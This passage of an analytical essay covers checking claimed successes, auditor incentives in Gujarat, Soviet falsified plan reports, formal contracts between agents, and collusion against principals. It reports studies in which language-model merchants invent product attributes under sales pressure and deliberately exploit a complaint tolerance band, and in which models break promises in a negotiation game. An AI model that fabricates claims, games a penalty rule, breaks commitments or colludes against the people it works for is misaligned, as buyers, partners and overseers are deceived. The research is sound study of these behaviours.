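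The proof supports a weaker result than the theorem states. Su defines the gaming rate as the false share of claimed successes, and in the model a check turns any false claim it catches into an admitted failure. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 claims, of which 900 are false. The three checks let through about 112 false claims alongside the 100 true ones, so more than half of the remaining claimed successes are false. The product does limit the share of all submitted claims that are false and get through, which is about 11 per cent here. If detection only cancels the gain, an agent also has no reason to stop lying, because each attempt still has some chance of success. That is why the fine in the earlier example had to be nine times the gain.

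The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness. Suppose three auditors check the depot's log, one against the invoices, another against the parts records and the third against the mechanics' timesheets, but the depot wrote all of these documents. In 40 per cent of false claims, the depot has forged the whole set and no auditor can tell. Each auditor catches five-sixths of the remaining false claims, and therefore half of all false claims. The formula still gives 12.5 per cent as the share of false claims that get past all three auditors, but the actual share is just over 40 per cent. Adding more auditors of the same kind would make almost no difference, and once the depots understood the weakness they would forge the whole set every time.

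A weaker check from a different source would help more. If someone telephones the factories that were supposed to receive the machines and catches 30 per cent of false claims of every kind, the share that gets through falls from about 40 per cent to 28 per cent. Su recommends choosing audits at random and, when publishing a gaming rate, stating where independence fails.

Checks also have to be worth their cost. In a simulation by Su, an agent that received a bonus for claiming success, without any check, succeeded at 54.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 54.4 per cent without the bonus. A third of its claimed successes were false in both cases. Under a contract that required every task to be checked and paid only for verified success, the false share fell to 15 per cent, but the cost per task rose by about 60 per cent. Su built the agent's tendency to overclaim into the simulation, so these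 figures illustrate the model but do not test it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors can also have an incentive to report falsely. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, and the average price was around 24,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so an honest auditor who charged the average price would have lost about 16,000 on each one.

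Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed the auditors' terms in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
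- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system and found its reports unreliable. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeats. If factories had produced this cluster by carefully controlling their emissions, the repeat readings would have shown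 it too. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new terms applied, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. Six months after the last audits, the plants were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants).

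The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which left plants slightly over it with less to fear from an honest report. The size of the estimate also depends on a few control plants with very high readings. The estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, but they argue against the cap because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

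The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. If the plant still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat readings. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor would still have to invent figures.

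Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new terms had been falling as they reduced emissions, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change that season could have caused the jump. The repeat readings probably had a separate effect too. Auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had previously had no reason to expect a check.

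The experiment also solved the commitment problem described earlier. The researchers announced the 20 per cent rate and paid for the repeat readings whether or not the auditors seemed honest. A regulator that copied the scheme would have to keep paying for repeat readings after the reports improved. It would also need to fund the auditors' fees, perhaps by charging every plant a standard amount regardless of which auditor it gets.

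### Soviet managers who reported success

Soviet managers called the fictional goods they added to reports of plan fulfilment *pripiski*. A factory director who fell one percentage point short of a monthly plan could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, examined two sets of records of how managers covered up such failures. One summarises 59 trials from a campaign in 1946–47. The other contains 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members, considered proven.

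Among cases where the size of the fraud was recorded, it averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases. Managers who lied seldom claimed much more than the plan, although larger claims would have earned them more. In the 16 party cases where the claim was recorded, the lowest was 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9 per cent. A bigger lie would have been riskier and might have raised the next year's target.

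Harrison sketches a model in which a manager must report the quota and divides resources between producing goods and faking them. In the depot model with *k* at 3, for example, the manager reports 100 units at the lowest cost by producing 75 and faking 25. If the planners raise the quota to 120, the manager produces 90 and fakes 30. If the quota stays at 100 but a bad harvest doubles the cost of real output, the manager produces 60 and fakes 40. Some lying is always worthwhile in this model, and ambitious plans and shortages both increase it.

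Customers often helped producers report invented deliveries, though in principle they should have exposed them. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August plan, which it completed only on 15 September. By the end of September it was 44 per cent behind again. The regional party secretary knew and told the director to catch up quietly. The factory reported success for September too, and the minister congratulated it on a prize. Its workers knew it had not earned one and started grumbling, which probably brought the fraud to light.

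Rural schemes often involved more people. In one district in 1958, party officials told farm managers to buy butter and other dairy products from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms sold these to the state as their own, at a loss, to help meet a delivery plan. In a Ukrainian district in 1960, the state buying office paid farms 680,000 roubles for 2,000 tons of potatoes that they promised to deliver in the spring. When spring came there were no potatoes, and the farms paid 1.4 million roubles to "buy them back". On paper, the farms had sold the potatoes and the office had bought and resold them at a profit.

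More paperwork would not reveal these false reports, because the farm, the buyer and the district party leaders all had something to gain from reporting success. Harrison's *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (2005) describes how Stalin tried to get independent information by creating separate hierarchies for planning, auditing, finance and law. But he did not trust these monitors either, and in the mid-1930s he put the security police in charge of watching them. Each additional layer was expensive, and the people in it could have their own reasons to lie.

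Punishment was unpredictable. In the first four months of the 1946–47 campaign, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted and passed four death sentences. Each additional accomplice on trial added about a year to the ringleader's prison sentence. In the party's own investigations, by contrast, four out of five cases ended with the manager's transfer to another post or something milder, and the penalty was not measurably related to the size of the fraud. The party considered prosecution in only about one case in seven. Harrison cites research by Jeffrey Grogger which found that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity, and concludes that Soviet managers faced neither most of the time.

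Staff who exposed a fraud got little protection from the authorities, and their superiors often retaliated. This discouraged the people best placed to check a factory's figures.

Harrison thinks the party was lenient partly because experienced managers were scarce and partly because some plans were impossible to fulfil. In the late 1950s, the party chief of Ryazan province, Aleksei Larionov, promised enormous increases in meat deliveries. The province slaughtered much of its livestock, counted some deliveries twice and reported future deliveries as already made. The scheme collapsed and Larionov shot himself. Harrison argues that the lies were better for consumers in the long run than honest fulfilment, which would have required slaughtering even more animals. Strict checks on whether an agent kept a promise can therefore do harm when the promise was foolish.

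The records are less useful for judging how common fraud was. They contain only discovered frauds, and officials probably chose the most serious for detailed reports. An average of 22 or 25 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what the typical manager did. Former Soviet officials who talked to Western researchers described small additions as routine and large ones as rare and dangerous. Harrison also found unusually few trials with three to five defendants, and infers that groups of that size were best at hiding their frauds. They would have been large enough to agree on a cover story but too small to include many potential informers. This explanation is plausible, but a gap in 59 selected cases is weak evidence for it.

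### Claims that nobody can verify

An online marketplace cannot test every seller's claim that a shirt is organic or a cream has passed clinical trials, in the way that an engineering college can repeat a pollution reading. It sees only complaints, and some misled buyers never complain while some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a marketplace with language models as the merchants. A product listing is an advertised obligation in the sense that the seller undertakes to supply what it describes, and the seller's future sales depend on whether buyers think they received it.

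The researchers built their markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's recorded attributes, then wrote a listing. It could include only the attributes it had seen, add others that happened to be on record, or invent some. The researchers measured fabrication as the share of added attributes that the record did not support.

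When models were told to be honest but faced competitive pressure to win sales, their fabrication rates ranged from 63 to 80 per cent. Yang and colleagues tried rewording the instruction as polite requests, strict orders, ethical appeals and checklists, but this helped little. Only a warning about damage to the merchant's reputation made a large difference, and only for two of the four models, whose rates fell to 48 and 43 per cent under the strongest pressure to win. Language models acting as shoppers did not correct the problem, as they chose a listing with one invented feature over the honest version at least 80 per cent of the time.

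The marketplace in the simulation gives each merchant a rating *r* between 0 and 1, shown as stars, and a lower rating means fewer sales. In each round, the rating recovers slightly and then falls by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the complaint rate, τ is a tolerance band and *c* sets the overall strength. In the experiment τ was about 0.075, so a seller lost nothing if no more than 7.5 per cent of its buyers complained. The band is there because honest sellers draw some complaints by mistake. Without it, a penalty strong enough to deter liars would steadily wear down honest sellers' ratings.

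The factor 1 + λ*r* makes the penalty harsher for sellers with high ratings, because buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less and the same lie produces fewer complaints. With λ at about 3.6 and a complaint rate of 17.5 per cent, the penalty for a seller with the highest rating is 4.6 times the penalty for one with the lowest. This correction is right if buyers misled by the highest-rated seller are 4.6 times less likely to complain than those misled by the lowest-rated one. The marketplace cannot identify which buyers were misled, so it cannot measure that ratio, and the researchers had to assume it.

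Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty with no band and 96 per cent under three established methods of scoring complaints. The penalty also did best on a combined measure that counts misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales. It protected buyers partly by reducing the sales of merchants that kept lying.

On its own, the penalty barely changed how much the merchants lied. Fabrication fell sharply only when the researchers also added a note to a merchant's instructions after its rating had dropped. The note, which didn't mention honesty, told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, fabrication was 57 percentage points lower for Gemma and 62 points lower for Llama, the two models that lied most, and 17 and 34 points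 lower for the other two. A vaguer note added at the same moments had almost no effect. When the researchers removed the effective note once the rating recovered, the merchants started lying again.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, with merchants lying when there is no penalty and stopping when they lose sales. The design does not fully establish this, because no group received the effective note at the same moments without having been penalized. The note's wording may therefore explain part of the effect. The researchers report that showing a version of the note in every round made merchants more honest even when lying carried no penalty. A real marketplace might also be unable to add the note, because it would belong in the seller's software, and a seller that profits from lying has no reason to install it.

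The tolerance band lets sellers mislead some buyers without penalty. Suppose satisfied buyers complain 5 per cent of the time and misled buyers 55 per cent. A seller that misleads one buyer in twenty then has a complaint rate of 7.5 per cent and incurs no penalty. Sellers can mislead more buyers as misled buyers become less likely to complain, and the penalty stops working when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. When the researchers told their merchants to exploit the band, the merchants exceeded it, with fabrication rates of 47 to 77 per cent, and lost their ratings. This is limited reassurance, because all four models date from 2025 or earlier and a more capable one might calculate the limit better.

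The simulation leaves out much of what happens in real markets. A formula generated the complaints. Sellers could not collude, escape a bad rating by returning under a new name, or file complaints against rivals. The simulation also treated the catalogue as a complete record of each product, so a true attribute missing from it counted as invented.

The band is also hard to set. Yang and colleagues propose estimating the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works if honest sellers are the largest group. Their results suggest that honest sellers may not be the largest group when language models write the listings. If every seller lies about equally and 30 per cent of buyers complain, the marketplace will treat 30 per cent as the rate of mistaken complaints, set the band at 45 per cent and punish nobody. To find out honest sellers' complaint rate, it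 would have to buy and test a random sample of products.

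## Agents who contract with one another

Two depots share a test bench, and nobody above them decides who looks after it. Each uses the bench after the other. Cleaning it after use costs a depot 1, and finding it dirty costs a depot 2:

| | B cleans | B leaves it dirty |
|---|---|---|
| A cleans | A −1, B −1 | A −3, B 0 |
| A leaves it dirty | A 0, B −3 | A −2, B −2 |

Each depot saves 1 by not cleaning, whatever the other does. Both therefore leave the bench dirty and each loses 2, although each would lose only 1 if both cleaned. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both depots could advertise an obligation to clean, but neither has a reason to keep it.

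The depots can solve the problem with a formal contract, as defined in *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). One agent proposes how much the agents will pay one another, depending on the situation and on what each of them does. Any other agent can veto the proposal. If all accept, the payments take place automatically. They always add up to zero, so whatever one agent pays, the others receive.

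In their example, which uses the payoffs above, an agent that defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel:

| | B cleans | B leaves it dirty |
|---|---|---|
| A cleans | A −1, B −1 | A −1.5, B −1.5 |
| A leaves it dirty | A −1.5, B −1.5 | A −2, B −2 |

Cleaning is now better for each depot whatever the other does. Both gain by signing, because each expects to lose 2 without the contract and 1 with it. Any fine above 1 would work, since a depot saves 1 by not cleaning.

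A depot that has signed may still leave the bench dirty and pay, much as a party to a levelled commitment contract may pay to withdraw. Christoffersen and colleagues contrast this with contracts that bind agents to particular actions without payment. Such a contract would work for the bench, where both depots gain, but not where one agent must do all the work for another's benefit. Voluntary gifts do not solve the problem either, because a selfish agent will keep its money when the time comes to give it.

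### Why the proposer wants the best outcome

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that formal contracts lead to the highest possible total reward in a large class of games. In these games, called Markov games, the current state and everyone's actions determine the rewards and the odds of each possible next state. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Every agent sees the state, and the contract can depend on the state and on everyone's actions.
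- The agents can choose from a rich set of contracts, which includes every pattern of payments up to *R*/(1 − γ), where *R* is the largest reward or loss possible in one round and γ (gamma) is the weight on the next round relative to this one.
- One agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal before play begins.

The result holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each agent's plan must be its best choice from every point in the game onwards. This excludes threats that an agent would not want to carry out. For the bench, the argument runs as follows:

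1. Depot B loses 2 without a contract, so it vetoes anything worse. The best possible total is −2, so depot A can get at most 0.
2. Depot A can get exactly 0 by proposing the fine of 1.5 together with a signing fee of 1 from B. Both depots clean, A ends with 0 and B with −2.
3. Depot B is then indifferent and might refuse. But it would gain by accepting a fee of 0.99, or of 0.999. If it refused only a fee of exactly 1, A could always improve on its offer and would have no best one, so this cannot be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, B accepts.

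The proposer receives everything above a fixed amount, so it has an incentive to make the total as large as possible, but the other agents gain nothing from the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the payments to make the division fairer, though this may lower the total. For the bench, banning signing fees would split the gain equally without lowering the total.

If losses can reach 3 a round and γ is 0.99, the theorem allows contracts with fines of up to 300. A fine slightly above 1 is enough for the bench, but in other games an agent might have to risk more than it owns.

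The theorem also fails if the right to propose passes between agents. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Christoffersen and colleagues describe, the first agent keeps this right only as long as it cooperates and the other defects. In one equilibrium, it proposes a contract that requires these actions, even though they lower the total payoff from −2 to −3 a round, because otherwise the other agent would make the next proposal.

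### Training agents to use contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues tested whether selfish agents could learn to use such contracts through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase its reward. They trained groups of two, four and eight agents and ran each set-up five times. For each game, the researchers supplied one type of contract, and the proposer chose only the amount.

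- **Public Goods:** each agent may invest up to one unit, and the group shares a return of 1.2 per unit equally. The contract fines agents for whatever they hold back.
- **Harvest:** apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. The contract fines agents for eating apples from sparse patches.
- **Cleanup:** apples grow only if a river is clean. The contract pays an agent for each piece of waste it removes.
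- **Emergency Merge:** an ambulance stuck behind other cars loses 100 per time step, while each car loses 1. The contract pays cars for letting the ambulance through.

In Public Goods with eight agents, an agent that invests 1 gets back only 0.15, so investing is worthwhile when the fine for not investing is above 0.85. The contract allowed fines of up to 1.2. If everyone invests fully, nobody pays a fine.

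In the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups of all three sizes reached the best joint result. Standard training worked less well in the larger versions of Cleanup, probably because the proposer judged contracts before the agents had learned to respond to them. The researchers therefore had the agents spend most of their training playing under randomly chosen contracts, and only then learn which ones to propose and accept. With this method, contracting did at least as well as a central controller trained to maximise total reward in Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there was so much space that the agents hardly competed, and those trained without contracts did best.

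Contracting often beat the central controller, but a perfect controller could have copied whatever the contracting agents did. Christoffersen and colleagues attribute the controller's weaker results to the huge number of joint actions it had to explore. The experiments also helped the agents considerably. The researchers had already identified the behaviour worth rewarding or fining, which is often the hard part of writing a contract. In the final phase of training, only two of the agents other than the proposer could veto each proposal, so in a group of eight, five agents had no veto.

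### When the record is wrong

The theorem assumes that the contract can respond to what each agent really did. Suppose instead that the depots rely on a camera. It records a dirty bench as dirty with probability *q*, and wrongly records a clean one as dirty with probability *p*. If the fine is *F*, a depot that cleans pays 1 for the cleaning and an average of *pF* in fines. A depot that does not clean pays an average of *qF*. The fines that it receives depend on the other depot's record and do not affect this choice. The contract therefore secures cleaning only if

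(*q* − *p*)*F* ≥ 1.

| Dirty bench recorded as dirty (*q*) | Clean bench recorded as dirty (*p*) | Smallest fine | Average fines paid by a depot that always cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 40% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | No fine works | – |

If both depots always clean, each on average receives as much in mistaken fines as it pays. But with the camera in the fourth row, there is a 48 per cent chance at any one time that exactly one depot is wrongly fined and has to pay the other 5. If a depot can pay no more than 3 in fines, the contract works only with a camera for which *q* exceeds *p* by at least 1/3.

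Since each fine goes to the other depot, that depot gains from every recorded breach, real or not, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had a reason to overlook violations. A depot might smear oil on the bench before the camera photographs it. If the depots report on each other and both are believed, each will always report a dirty bench. Then *q* and *p* are both 1, and no fine makes any difference.

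The depots could send the fines to an outside fund instead. This would remove the reward for false reports, but also for true ones. If depot A left the bench dirty and faced a fine of 1.5, it could offer B 0.5 to keep quiet, and both would be better off.

Agents who share their results can contract without recording who cleaned. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study agents who commit in advance to give one another a proportion of their future rewards, and they calculate the smallest proportion that makes cooperation each agent's best choice. For the bench, that proportion is one-third. A depot that cleans then bears two-thirds of its own cost of 1 and receives one-third of the 2 that it saves the other, so it breaks even on cleaning. Sharing results requires accurate accounts, including the cost of cleaning. Willis and colleagues find that agents in some larger groups would have to share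 almost everything they earn.

### Teams and balanced budgets

Sometimes the agents can observe only a joint result. Suppose two mechanics overhaul an engine together, and its value equals the sum of their efforts, *a*₁ + *a*₂. Effort costs each mechanic *a*²/2. Their surplus, value minus cost, is largest when each puts in 1 unit, which produces a value of 2 at a total cost of 1. If they share the value equally, each receives only half of what another unit of effort adds, so each puts in 0.5. The surplus is then 0.75 instead of 1.

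Changing the shares would not lead both agents to put in 1 unit, because each would have to receive the whole value of any extra effort, and they have only that value to divide between them. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmstrom proved more generally that no smooth sharing rule leads all members of a team to work efficiently when they choose their efforts privately and divide exactly what they produce.

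Holmstrom proposed bringing in an outsider so that the team's pay need not equal the value of what it produces. The outsider could pay each mechanic 1 if the engine is worth 2 and keep everything if it is worth less. Each mechanic then earns 1 for effort that costs 0.5, and would earn nothing by working less. But the outsider profits when the team fails, so it could secretly offer one mechanic 0.6 to do no work. That mechanic would gain 0.1, the outsider would keep 0.4, and the other mechanic would have worked without pay.

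The contract for the bench does not need an outsider because the record shows which depot did not clean, so that depot can pay the one that did. If the record showed only that somebody had left the bench dirty, the depots would have to fine each other, and the fines would cancel. For this reason, Christoffersen and colleagues give special attention to games in which the next state reveals who deviated from the plan, where a much simpler set of contracts is enough.

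An outsider that can pay agents but not fine them has less power. *K-Implementation* shows that the least it must pay to bring about a chosen outcome is the total of what each agent could gain by being the only one to deviate. If the outcome is already an equilibrium, the cost is zero. For example, two users must choose between a fast server and a slow one, and both do badly if they choose the same one. The outsider promises the first user a large sum if both choose the fast server, and the second a large sum if both choose the slow one. The first then always chooses the fast server and the second the slow one, so the outsider never has to pay.

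For the bench, each depot would gain 1 by being the only one not to clean, so the outsider would have to pay 2, which is as much as the depots gain in total from cooperating. The fine between the depots achieves the same result at no cost.

### When everyone makes offers at once

A formal contract has one proposer and takes effect only if everyone agrees. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) instead let all players make binding offers before the game begins, each promising the others side payments that depend on what all the players do. They show that the result can be inefficient even when everyone knows everything relevant and contracts cost nothing to write.

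The reason is that a player can use promises to change its own later behaviour as well as the other player's. Suppose the bench needs an overhaul, which costs a depot 7. One overhaul is worth 6 to each depot, and two are worth 10 to each:

| | B overhauls | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A overhauls | A 3, B 3 | A −1, B 6 |
| A does not | A 6, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

If each depot promises the other 4 for an overhaul, both do the work, the payments cancel and each ends up with 3. But A can do better by changing its promises while B's remains in force. A promises B 2 if B does an overhaul, and 4 if A does one itself. The second promise cancels the reward A would have received from B, so B knows that A will not do the work. B still does its own overhaul, because the payment of 2 more than covers its loss of 1. A gets 4, B gets 1 and the total falls from 6 to 5.

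A could get almost 5 by reducing the payment for B's overhaul to just over 1. Whatever B has promised, A can get at least this much by making its own overhaul expensive enough and paying B just enough to do the work alone. B can do the same to A. Each would therefore abandon any arrangement that gave it much less than 5, but two overhauls yield only 6 altogether, so no fixed pair of offers can lead both depots to do the work.

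Cleaning the bench is less vulnerable. A depot could use the same method to get the other to clean alone and end up 1 better off than without any promises. But it also gains 1 when both clean, so it has no reason to upset the arrangement.

*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making binding offers can sustain some efficient outcomes that simultaneous offers would upset. Players can also make their promises depend on one another. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014), each player's contract takes effect only if it matches everyone else's. If A changed its terms, B's promise would lapse and both depots would get nothing, so A would do better to keep the agreement.

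Celik and Peters also show that an offer can influence the other agents by revealing private information. In one of their examples, two firms might form a cartel. Everyone knows that the first firm has a unit cost of 48 and that the second is equally likely to have a cost of 52 or 80. If the first firm refuses to join and learns nothing about its rival's cost, it can expect a profit of about 204 from competing. If the second firm's offer reveals its cost, the first can expect 256 against a high-cost rival or 144 against a low-cost one, an average of 200. The first firm is therefore slightly more willing to join a cartel when the offer will reveal its rival's cost.

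### Collusion against the principal

The theorem about formal contracts is limited because the total payoff being maximised includes only the agents in the game. A contract that benefits them can still harm others, as a cartel agreement harms its members' customers. If the agents work for a principal who is not party to the contract, the best result for them may be to do less work.

Suppose head office gives 10 to whichever depot returns more machines, and 5 to each if they tie. Working hard costs a depot 4:

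| | B works hard | B takes it easy |
|---|---|---|
| A works hard | A 1, B 1 | A 6, B 0 |
| A takes it easy | A 0, B 6 | A 5, B 5 |

Each depot does best by working hard, whatever the other does. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma for the depots, and they can escape it in the same way, by signing a contract under which a depot that works hard pays the other 1.5. Both then take it easy and earn 5 instead of 1, while head office pays the same 10 for less work.

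Agents sometimes collude without a contract. If head office pays the winner only 8, a depot that works hard while the other takes it easy earns 4, less than the 5 it would earn by taking it easy too. If both work hard, neither gains by stopping. The scheme therefore has two equilibria, and the depots prefer the one in which both take it easy. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, describes this as a common defect of schemes that look best for the principal in theory.

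Head office can remove the lazy equilibrium by raising the winner's payment back to 10. If both depots then work hard, they tie and head office never has to pay the larger sum. Glover similarly finds that when the principal can audit each agent's effort, an agent's pay should be highest when the audits suggest that it worked and the other did not, to prevent tacit collusion. Such payments do not stop agents from colluding through a binding contract with a large enough fine, as the depots' agreement shows.

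Glover discusses two other remedies. The principal can let agents confess without punishment that they are not following the intended plan, so that their collusion breaks down. Or it can use the agents' relationship by paying them for their combined results over a long period, which gives each a reason to watch the other and to stop cooperating if the other shirks. However, if either agent can do the work equally well, they may agree to take turns unless the incentives are strong.

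Agents also have to enforce their side agreements. Glover quotes the economist Jean Tirole, who points out that an organisation can forbid its members to make such agreements. The agents may then be unable to enforce them in court and have to rely on repeated dealings with one another. Celik and Peters find another limit on collusion when agents have private information. If these agents collude through contracts that depend on one another, the principal can sometimes achieve results that would be vulnerable to collusion under earlier theories.

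Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta (2021), in *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection*, calculate how two agents could exploit a payment rule. The principal pays each agent its output times (λ − total output), so the price per unit falls as the agents produce more. For two equally able agents at a standard level of ability, the best value of λ is 1. Each then produces 0.25 on average if they compete, or about 0.17 if they collude to raise the price. If random variation in output is ignored, collusion increases each agent's payoff by about 4 per cent and reduces the principal's profit by 56 per cent. If one agent is more able than the other, it may do all the work and pay the other to produce nothing.

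Agents can keep what they gain by colluding if the contract is fixed and lasts a limited number of rounds. If the relationship continues indefinitely, the principal can compare each agent's average output with what it would be if the agents competed, and cut their pay if both averages are too far from those levels. With enough data, the principal will almost certainly detect the collusion and will rarely punish honest agents. But the principal must know the agents' abilities, and may miss collusion that keeps output within the margin allowed for chance.

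### Paying agents not to do harm

One agent can also contract to pay another for restraint. Suppose depot A could take on a noisy job that would earn it 2 but cost its neighbour B 5. If B pays A 3 to refuse the job, A is 1 better off and B is 2 better off than if A had accepted it.

The prospect of such payments can lead agents to create threats. Suppose A has no noisy work, but could spend 3 on a machine that would earn it 2 and cost B 5. Without a contract, A would not buy it. But if A can propose a contract after buying the machine, it can demand nearly 5 for leaving it switched off. A then makes a profit of almost 2, B loses almost 5, and the machine is never used. The theorem still holds because it takes the starting position as given. Once A has bought the machine and wasted the 3, the contract produces the best total still possible.

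A threat is less useful if carrying it out would hurt the agent that made it. If running the machine would cost A more than it earned A, B could refuse to pay and expect A to leave it off. An agent that wants payment for restraint therefore has a reason to make the harm profitable for itself, or to commit itself irreversibly to carrying out the threat. The refrigerant factories that produced extra waste gas to earn carbon credits responded to a similar incentive.

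One remedy is to give B a right to quiet. A would then have to pay B at least 5 to run a machine that would earn only 2, so A would not buy it. If a different machine earned 8, A could compensate B and still keep up to 3. Another remedy is to calculate payments from the situation before anyone knew that contracts would be available, though this baseline would go out of date like any other.

### Language models that negotiate contracts

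In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would keep promises to one another and whether contracts would help. Their test, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a board of 16 red, blue and green squares. Each player has to cross the board, and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every square it enters. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. Otherwise, it scores nothing.

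The boards vary in how much the players need each other. On 20 boards, both players can finish alone. On another 20, which Wyse and colleagues call mutually dependent, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red player can finish alone but the blue player needs help. The researchers told the models to pursue their own scores.

In the main version, players promise to give up chips when the other player later reaches a square of a particular colour, rather than swapping chips directly. They can break these promises, and a player who has already secured its own route may gain by doing so, because every chip it keeps is worth 5 points.

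On average, the six models failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises. The rate was 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, 23 per cent for GPT-4.1, 39 per cent for Qwen3-235B, 53 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B. These figures include both deliberate betrayals and promises that a player could not keep because it had run out of the right chips.

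The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a program recorded which player would pay for which squares and transferred the chips automatically. A player who could not pay scored zero. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a separate language model decided whether it covered each move.

| | Both finish, mutually dependent boards | Both finish, all boards | Later promises broken |
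|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 61% | 60% | 32% |
| Coded contract | 79% | 79% | 29% |
| Natural-language contract | 46% | 57% | 33% |

Coded contracts helped more players to finish, but they hardly changed how often the models broke their non-binding promises. The main benefit seems to be that players needed to rely less on such promises, and they made 38 per cent fewer of them. A binding contract adds less when neither side has to wait for the other to perform. In a version of the game where players could swap chips immediately, a coded contract raised the share of games in which both players finished only from 65 to 71 per cent.

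It is less obvious why natural-language contracts did worse than no contracts on the mutually dependent boards. Both natural-language and coded contracts covered roughly 1.3 squares per player. Each player needed two, so the players usually had to make further deals. They proposed 1.4 deals per game under natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 under coded ones. When they declined a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time under natural-language contracts and 74 per cent under coded ones. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models relied too heavily on an agreement that did not cover everything they needed. The judge wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, so mistakes of that kind cannot explain the difference.

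On boards where only the blue player needed help, coded contracts raised its average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the red player's. Both could have gained. For instance, a red player that could score 70 alone could pay for one of the blue player's squares in return for payment for two of its own, leaving red with 75 points and blue with 65. But the red player would have to notice a route across blue squares that it would not otherwise take. Both players did better than they could have done alone in only 6 per cent of pairs with a coded contract, and in none without a contract.

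A third type of contract let players promise each other points for reaching the goal, which made it easier to use a strong bargaining position. On the boards where only the blue player needed help, 39 per cent of these agreements gave points to just one player. When the red player issued an ultimatum, it received an average of 7.4 more points than it promised to give. With GPT-4.1, the red player gained a net 12.9 points when both players could see each other's position and chips, compared with 5.1 when they could not. On the other boards, where neither side had a general advantage, the player who opened the negotiation still received about 60 per cent of the promised points. In theory, a sole proposer making a take-it-or-leave-it offer would take the whole gain, but these players could make counter-offers.

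Each model played only against copies of itself, so the results do not show what would happen if a model that usually keeps its promises met one that usually breaks them. Wyse and colleagues ran each set-up once per board, or five times with GPT-4.1. All six models date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Like the merchants in the simulated marketplace, they may be a poor guide to how more capable agents would exploit an agreement.
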